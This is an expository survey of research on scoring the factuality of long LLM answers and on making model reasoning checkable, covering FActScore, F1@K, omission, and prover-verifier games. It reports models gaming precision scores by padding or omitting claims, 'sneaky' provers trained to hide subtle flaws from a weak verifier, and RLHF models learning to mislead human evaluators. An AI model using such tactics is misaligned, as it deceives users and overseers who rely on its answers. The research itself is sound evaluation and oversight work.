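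A model can raise its expected precision by leaving out doubtful claims if it can identify them at least roughly. If every claim has the same 90% chance of being right, expected precision is 90% whether the model makes two claims or fifty. But suppose it could make ten claims about someone, five with a 95% chance of being right and five with a 60% chance. If it makes all ten, its expected precision is 77.5%, and the reader gets 7.75 true claims on average. Making only the safer five raises expected precision to 95% but gives the reader an average of only 4.75 true claims.

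Vague answers can also score well. A model that isn't sure when Johnson received her medal could write "in the 2010s", which is true, instead of guessing 2014. The decade is better than a wrong year but less useful than the right one.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that nobody would dispute. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that an answer could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Joe Biden is a human. To see how far such claims could raise scores, they trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write poor biographies. One version of each model wrote trivial statements, and another repeated the easiest facts in different words.

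| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Trivial biographies also raised Mistral's precision from 61.7% to 84.8% under SAFE, even though SAFE checks claims with web search. Repetition worked badly for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know a fact to benefit from repeating it.

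In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals.

Core is a filter that runs after a system has extracted the claims and before it checks them. It starts with a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". It then gives each claim $c$ the weight

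$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

which is close to zero if the statements in $H$ make the claim almost certain. Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. It also ignores claims that follow from $H$. With this filter, the padded biographies never scored higher than the originals.

On medical questions, the filter lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and the study has no human verdicts to show which figure is more accurate. Core still measures only precision, so it can't detect omissions, and a biography consisting of one informative, true sentence would score 100%.

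### Counting supported claims with F1@K

SAFE deals with short answers by requiring a certain number of supported claims for a full score. VeriScore and *FactReasoner* (2025) use the same measure, called F1@K. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. The last formula is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. The score is zero if $S$ is zero.

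When $K = 64$, an answer with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 10/64, or 0.16, so its F1@K score is 0.27. An answer with 48 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, for a score of 0.77. The longer answer therefore scores higher despite its 12 unsupported claims.

It can also encourage guessing. For answers with no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

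$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+N+K}.$$

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the answer that scored 0.77, the threshold is about 39%. If the model added ten claims to that answer and only five were supported, precision would fall from 80% to 76%, but the score would rise to 0.79. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's precision.

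The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that evaluators use a number because they usually can't list everything an ideal long answer should include. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in all the responses they collected for a type of question, so adding wordier models to the test could lower an answer's score. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets brittle because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

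A more serious problem is that F1@K gives every true claim the same weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache. A complete answer might need only eight claims, which would score 0.22 at $K = 64$. The chatbot could raise its score by adding true claims about the drug's history and brand names while leaving out the warning that people with a stomach ulcer shouldn't take it. Two answers with twenty true claims each would score 0.48, even if one included the ulcer warning and the other had a brand name in its place.

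### Half-truths

The answer without the warning resembles what fact-checkers call a half-truth. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines this as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a headline that says electronic gadgets are mandatory for a 2023 e-census but doesn't mention that the government will provide them. A chatbot may leave out the ulcer warning unintentionally, but the danger to a reader with an ulcer is the same.

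The ibuprofen answer contains no clue that anything is missing, so a checker has to compare it with something else. *SEPSIS* (2023), a study of deception by omission, borrows the questions who, what, when, where and why from journalism. These questions would reveal a missing date in a biography, but they are too general to prompt a checker to ask about ulcers.

Other coverage of the same events gives a more specific comparison. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a language model compares a news story with related reports, looks for information the story left out, and infers why it was omitted. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that writes out the missing fact, which could also help a human checker. These methods were built to classify news as true or false, and they depend on someone else having published the missing fact.

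### Training on claim scores

The incentive to omit claims matters more when developers use the scores to choose or train models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with a faster version of VeriScore. In the first stage, the original model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and they taught it to imitate the highest-precision answer to each. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision may have caused the drop, although this stage also taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

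Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues considered three rewards, which they combined as

$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first term is roughly precision. The second term rewards detail. $B$, which is meant to keep answers relevant, is 1 if the original model judges the new answer better than its own and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

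The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
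| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When Chen and colleagues used precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the table doesn't show what they write, that rewarding factuality alone produces much shorter and less detailed answers. The win rate fell, which they attribute to less relevant facts. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer was that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

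Also rewarding detail made this worse, because true general statements about a subject count as detail. The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50%. The researchers' main model uses the precision and relevance rewards and gives no weight to detail.

Some omissions were clearly improvements. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model's answer leaves out Quine and an invented founder, and adds the hospital's address.

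The study had no human evaluation, and the win rate is a weak test for omissions because model judges often failed to notice them in Fox and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o might therefore prefer an answer that had lost an important warning.

### A second training experiment

Li, Wang and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward for the average truthfulness of its claims, as estimated by a small model, and no reward for covering more facts. Recall in the table is the count-based measure used in F1@K, with $K$ set to 32 for LongWiki and 64 for the other two benchmarks.

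| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| LongFact | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Factory | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

On LongWiki, the average number of supported claims per answer fell from about 21 to 12, counting at most 32 per answer. This is the clearest measured case of a model learning to leave true claims out, but recall hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Training the original model on FActScore gave a similar result, with recall falling from 0.66 to 0.53 on LongWiki and rising slightly on the other two. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that FActScore rewards consistently lower recall.

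Quality seems to have suffered even where recall didn't. The model trained on truthfulness alone had a win rate against the original of 37% on LongFact and 15% on Factory. Li and colleagues also penalised long answers during training, which could have contributed to the losses, but runs with other rewards kept recall high.

To discourage answers that leave claims out, the researchers also rewarded coverage. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the original model and made a checklist of the claims that Wikipedia supported, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. With their preferred mix of rewards for truthfulness and for covering the checklist, recall on LongWiki was 0.68, precision was 0.55, and the win rate on LongFact was 95%.

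The checklist can restore only facts that appeared in at least one of the eight sampled answers. If the original model never mentioned ulcers when asked about ibuprofen, the checklist wouldn't either.

### Lists of what an answer should contain

An outside list of required content can include facts that the model never mentions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used web sources to draft a list of required content for each question, and people revised it. The lists average about 15 checks. Some checks allow a choice, such as "mention at least two of the following" seven dishes, so that answers with different valid examples can score equally well.

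Each check belongs to one of three tiers, called answer-critical, valuable and context. If an answer meets $m$ of a tier's checks, partly meets $p$, omits $o$ and contradicts $c$, its score for the tier is

$$s = \frac{m + 0.5p - 2c}{m + p + o + 2c}.$$

The answer-critical tier makes up 60% of the overall score, the valuable tier 30% and the context tier 10%.

Suppose the ibuprofen question has four answer-critical checks: the dose, the time between doses, the daily maximum and the ulcer warning. An answer that omits only the warning scores 0.75 on this tier and 85% overall. An answer that instead tells people with ulcers that the drug is safe for them scores 0.20 on the tier and 52% overall. Omitting one of four context items, such as a brand name, lowers the overall score by only 2.5 percentage points. Tiered scoring fixes the main fault of F1@K, but 85% still looks like a good score for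 an answer that could injure someone. Applying the all-must-pass rule to the answer-critical tier would reject that answer.

Among the 14 models tested, omissions were far more common than contradictions:

| Model | Overall score | Checks omitted | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 5.2% |
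| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Many of these omissions would do little harm, because well over half the checks are in the lower two tiers. Others happened because a model didn't recognise what was in the photograph. When the researchers named the subject in the question instead, most models' scores rose by 10 to 20 points. Having Gemini draft the lists may also have favoured Gemini models, which took three of the top four places. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the models in the same order when acting as judges, so the choice of judge doesn't explain this result.

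Writing such lists takes a lot of work. Jafari and colleagues automate it by extracting facts from retrieved documents and having a model rate how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. On one of their three datasets, though, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's precision on biographies was only 13%, but a claim counted as supported only if the retrieved documents contained it. The reference lists had about 11 facts per person, and GPT-4o-mini made about 2.5 times as many claims. Many of its "unsupported" claims may have been true but missing from the documents. Important facts missing from the documents could also be missing from the reference lists, in which case leaving them out of an answer would not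 count as an omission.

Training a model only to cover a list causes the opposite problem to training for precision. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical questions. Its answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time.

They then added a precision reward that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. Each item on the list is worth one credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns no extra credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is high enough. When they combined this reward with coverage, answers covered about as much of the list, and the win rate rose to 68.0%, with quality judged by a model as in the other training studies.

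### Do errors only move into omissions?

Scoring answers by precision alone gives models a strong incentive to leave claims out. Removing a false claim raises precision if the answer also contains a true one, and removing a doubtful claim usually does too. A model can therefore improve its score without replacing false claims with correct information. Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows how badly the score can fail, but they deliberately trained their models to write empty biographies, so it doesn't show that ordinary training for factuality produces such answers.

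The results suggest that training can reduce errors, not just replace them with omissions. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the average answer lost 12 unsupported claims and gained 6.5 supported ones. Li and colleagues' model dropped many supported claims on LongWiki, but it dropped more unsupported ones. Dividing average recall by average precision gives a very rough estimate that unsupported claims fell from 27 to 5 per answer, while supported claims fell by about 9.

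These counts don't show whether the lost claims were important. One lost ulcer warning could matter more than all the claims a model gained. GAMUT does separate omissions from contradictions, and Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted half as many checks as Opus 4.6 but omitted more. That is consistent with omissions replacing contradictions, but the comparison doesn't show whether training on claim scores caused the change. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on claim precision and count how many answer-critical facts it included before and after.

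## Training solutions to be checkable in 45 seconds

Training on claim scores changes which claims a model makes. Kirchner and colleagues instead tried to improve legibility, which is how easily someone can tell whether an answer is correct by reading it. They trained a large language model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check, and then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution.

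OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes a typical problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. Shawna is therefore 9, and her father is 45.

### Rewarding only the right answer

The researchers first trained the model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

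People given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the model before this training. OpenAI reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

### The prover and the verifier

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

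The same network plays the prover in two roles. It earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier in the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that do so in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt has an extra paragraph with instructions to include a subtle flaw and not point it out.

The game is meant to produce two properties. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the known answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1.

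- **Completeness:** the helpful prover $h$ solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution, so $c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$ for all $x$.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any sneaky prover $s$ in the same family of models, so $v(x,s(x)) = 0$ whenever $c(x,s(x)) = 0$.

Soundness fails when the verifier misses an error, and completeness fails when the verifier rejects a correct solution or the helpful prover gets the problem wrong. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how close the models came.

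The prover's reward is a function $r(v,q)$, where $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. In theory it should satisfy

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \ \text{ if } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fits the prover's assigned role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one gets a higher reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, with the verifier committing to its scores first and the prover responding. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function, so the result isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

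The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and $V'$ is a solution's verifier score minus the batch average. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Here are the rewards for four made-up solutions to the same problem.

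| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution C gets a lower reward than the incorrect solution B. The researchers deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because it made the training work better.

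A stricter reward, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, did worse. The researchers suspect that it let the two roles develop different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a sneaky solution by its style instead of finding its error. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly in the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance in the last.

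### How the solutions changed over the rounds

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier in one round become training data in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it.

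The verifiers became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted the training steps each needed to succeed. After the initial round, no attack worked within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

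When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. In one solution to the Shawna problem, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations", and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust, and the prover solved the problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

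OpenAI shows how the helpful prover's solution to the Shawna problem changed during training. The starting model wrote that Shawna's age was $3^2 = 9$, which is the right number, but the problem says to triple Aliya's age, not square it. After one round, the prover restated every fact at length before using it. After five rounds, it mostly used short sentences to work out one age at a time.

So the prover learned to divide its answer into steps that are easy to follow. Its prompt included an instruction to explain every step, but the researchers didn't enforce any format, and the verifier gave one score to the whole solution.

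### The test with hurried readers

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and excluded four whose results were no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. Contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false, and had to guess if they ran out of time. They couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. Nobody told them whether they were right, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue.

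In the sample task, the reader must check the total weight of a container and five animals. The problem and solution together run to about 240 words plus a long chain of sums, so 45 seconds leaves little time to think. The solution gets the correct total, 260 pounds, but includes the statement that the pink frog "is a green toad". Contractors had instructions to be lenient about such slips of language.

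Over the rounds of training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions only about as well as the starting model's, but the trained prover solved many more problems. Checkability training therefore avoided the loss of legibility caused by training on correctness alone.

Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so a contractor who accepted every solution would score only 50%. But the overall accuracy doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

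The incorrect solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result doesn't show that hurried readers would catch a model trying to mislead them.

The scoring also didn't match the contractors' task, because the researchers classified solutions by their final answers but asked contractors to judge the reasoning. A contractor who rejected the Shawna solution because of $3^2$ would have had a point, but would presumably have been counted as wrong.

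The test left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A better prover gets mixed results on harder problems, so some of its solutions may have been harder to judge because the problems were harder, not because of how it wrote them.

The main limitation for the question of decomposition is that the experiment compared training methods, not layouts. Solutions trained on correctness alone were longer, tried several approaches and were partly unintelligible, while those from checkability training were coherent and orderly. Any of these differences could have helped the readers, so the result can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the solutions into steps. Measuring that would require presenting the same solution in two layouts, as other studies have done. Contractors also gave one verdict on each solution, so the experiment didn't test whether judging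 step by step would have helped.

### Errors confined to one step

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often wrong in several places. One solution from the initial round calculates how long John spent on his third exam, given that he spent 45 minutes on the first, twice as long on the second, and three hours on all three. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. The right answer is 45 minutes.

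Later solutions often had a single flaw. In one from round 3, Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is that it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, they buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

Some flaws were in how the solution turned words into an equation. OpenAI shows two sneaky answers to the Shawna problem. In round 1, the solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, an error that anyone checking the arithmetic would find. In round 3, it states that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya but calculates her age as 3 × 5 = 15, and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to compare the first one with the words of the problem to find the error.

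Another late example, from round 3, has more obvious errors. Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives him 75 logs. The solution counts November as 11 days, ignores December and January, and subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14. It then divides 70 by 75, gets 16.67, and concludes that he needs 17 trees, when the right answer is 8. The solution convinced the small verifier, but many people would object to the claim that November has 11 days.

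To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. Most of each solution therefore became sounder, but GPT-4 could still find a bad portion.

An average score like FActScore's would therefore have gone up even though the answers were still wrong. The all-must-pass rule would have rejected them, provided the checker could recognise the bad part as well as GPT-4 did. In this case, training against a weak verifier mostly concentrated the errors in a few steps, where a stronger checker could still find them.

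Later sneaky solutions seemed harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study of ten contractors, who got one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain why the contractors got worse, but learning can't easily explain it, since practice should have made them better. They would also have scored lower if they had become more willing to accept solutions in general, because most sneaky solutions were wrong.

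Readers who don't have time to check every step are especially likely to miss an error confined to one step. If one of ten steps is wrong and a reader checks three at random, they have a 30% chance of finding the error.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how many small checks such a reader needs. Its model allows for human mistakes and sets limits on both missed errors and false alarms. As with the all-must-pass rule, adding checks reduces missed errors but increases false alarms.

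In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If one of ten requirements is broken and picks can repeat, the organiser needs 29 picks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all ten would be quicker. Small checks are much more powerful if each can expose an error anywhere in the answer. Freivalds' check, a randomised test for the product of two large matrices, does this and catches a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human effort, Zhang and colleagues found that five such checks met both error limits, while doing the multiplication once with the same effort did not. Checking one step of a written solution is usually more like checking one requirement of the schedule.

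### Training for approval alone

The game rewards the prover both for reaching the right answer and for convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without assigning it a helpful or sneaky role. Retraining the verifier between rounds still made it somewhat more robust, but contractors in the pilot study were no better at judging the solutions.

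Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* what can happen when nobody retrains the judge. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. The reward for questions about long passages came from a model that imitated human judgements. The reward for programming problems came from passing the two simplest tests, because a trial run had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

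Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a passage or 10 minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Missed errors before | Missed errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
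| Programs, reward from the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that programmers divide code into. Evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Training for approval removed some of the divisions that would have helped readers find the error.

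Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and wrong answers from these models misled evaluators far less often. This result and Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training on correctness made solutions harder to judge can both be true, because an unreadable solution can lower a reader's accuracy by causing false alarms without making its errors more convincing. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

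### The cost in accuracy and a separate translator

The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the helpful prover achieved half the improvement of the other model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. If both reports are right, the starting model solved roughly 40%.

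Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the loss might be avoided if one model worked out the answer by any method and a second turned the result into a readable proof. They also see a safety reason to separate the two tasks, because pressure to make a model's own reasoning look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver on correctness alone, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote each solution and earned rewards for keeping the solver's answer and for being convincing when that answer was right. They also trained a sneaky version of the translator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

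| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in a version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the translator's prompt included that answer and told it to end with it. The comparison with the single prover may also exaggerate the benefit, because that prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

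They didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions, and one of their examples suggests a problem. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator's proof has only two steps, one giving 42 books for yesterday and the other multiplying by 3 to get 126 for today. It then gives the answer, 168, without showing the sum 42 + 126.

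The sneaky translator's proof has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The steps are correct in both proofs, so a reader who checked only the steps would accept the wrong proof along with the right one. Both proofs leave out the step that would expose the error, which is adding the two numbers. Kim and Lee present the first proof as an improvement because it is shorter and gets to the point, and the sneaky one as more deceptive because it stops before the addition. The verifier belonged to a newer model family than the translator and may have been able to do the sum without seeing it written out.

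This is one example on an easy problem, and most readers could fill the gap. But it shows that a solution can become shorter and more convincing to a verifier by omitting a step that a person would want to check.

Some evidence suggests that people find rewritten reasoning easier to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning, with 25 people per group. On a five-point scale for how easily they could follow each step, participants rated DeepSeek R1's original reasoning 3.46, summaries of it 4.54, and explanations written afterwards 4.28. Participants also found the original reasoning much more mentally demanding. But these ratings measure how clear the text felt, and a smooth summary of faulty reasoning could feel just as clear.

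### Harder problems

Kirchner and colleagues used one set of fairly easy problems with solutions that follow much the same pattern. Language models now attempt far harder mathematics. OpenAI, for example, has since published its model's attempts at the research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. A person can read a solution to the Shawna problem in 45 seconds, but most readers would be unable to follow large parts of a research proof even with unlimited time, however clearly the model had set out its steps.

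In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked at harder tasks, with small models in place of human readers. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles used in law-school admissions. They showed a small model the beginning of each piece and tested whether it could finish the problem. Reasoning scored higher the more of it a small model could build on.

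More accurate models tended to score lower on how much they helped the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on this score. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one clear exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in helping the small models, so high accuracy doesn't always make reasoning less readable. Helping a small model finish a problem is different from helping it find an error, but Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in maths and logic.

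The prover-verifier game is also harder to run on difficult problems, because its rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. The researchers had an answer key for grade-school maths. Where there is no key, they suggest training on other problems with known answers, in the hope that the model will also write checkable solutions to the rest. They trained on only one dataset, so they couldn't test whether this works.

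## Human studies of how reasoning steps are laid out

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by training the model that wrote them. Another approach requires no training and changes only how solutions are displayed, for example by showing one step at a time or drawing the steps as a diagram. Three experiments with human readers have compared formats like these, and their results conflict. In the first, every structured layout beat plain text. In the second, readers given plain step-by-step text raised the fewest false alarms and were best at locating errors. In the third, readers found structured steps more useful but were no better at judging solutions with them.

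### The same solution in four layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates on grade-school maths. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50. The table sketches how a solution that wrongly takes a foot to be 10 inches might look in each of the study's four layouts.

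| Layout | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, and 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, and 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet. The area is 6 × 12 = 72 square feet. |
| One step at a time | "60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet", with buttons for the previous and next steps |
| Pseudo-code | Lines such as `width_feet = width_inches / 10`, beside a panel with the current value of each variable |
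| Graph | Boxes for 60 inches and 6 feet, joined by an arrow for the division |

The reasoning was the same in all four layouts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and fixed templates set how they appeared in each layout. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, all in the same layout, with no time limit. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, named the faulty step.

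| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students scored significantly higher on both accuracy and localisation with each of the three structured layouts than with plain text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. With the graph, students gave about one more correct verdict in every ten than with plain text.

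The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any layout. A layout could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Localisation, which rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, is better evidence because a student who rejects every solution still has to pick the step containing the error out of four to seven.

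Each student saw only one sound solution, so each layout received about 31 judgements of sound solutions, too few to show whether the structured layouts caused more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test covering all nine of their error types would have needed 18 solutions per student, which would have tired the students. But they could have kept to ten solutions by giving each student five of the nine error types and rotating the types between students.

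The three structured layouts also added several features at once that the plain text lacked. They all put the problem and a summary of its key figures beside the solution, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. The pseudo-code layout did not show one step at a time, yet it did about as well as the layout that did, so the summary and colours may explain much of the improvement over plain text.

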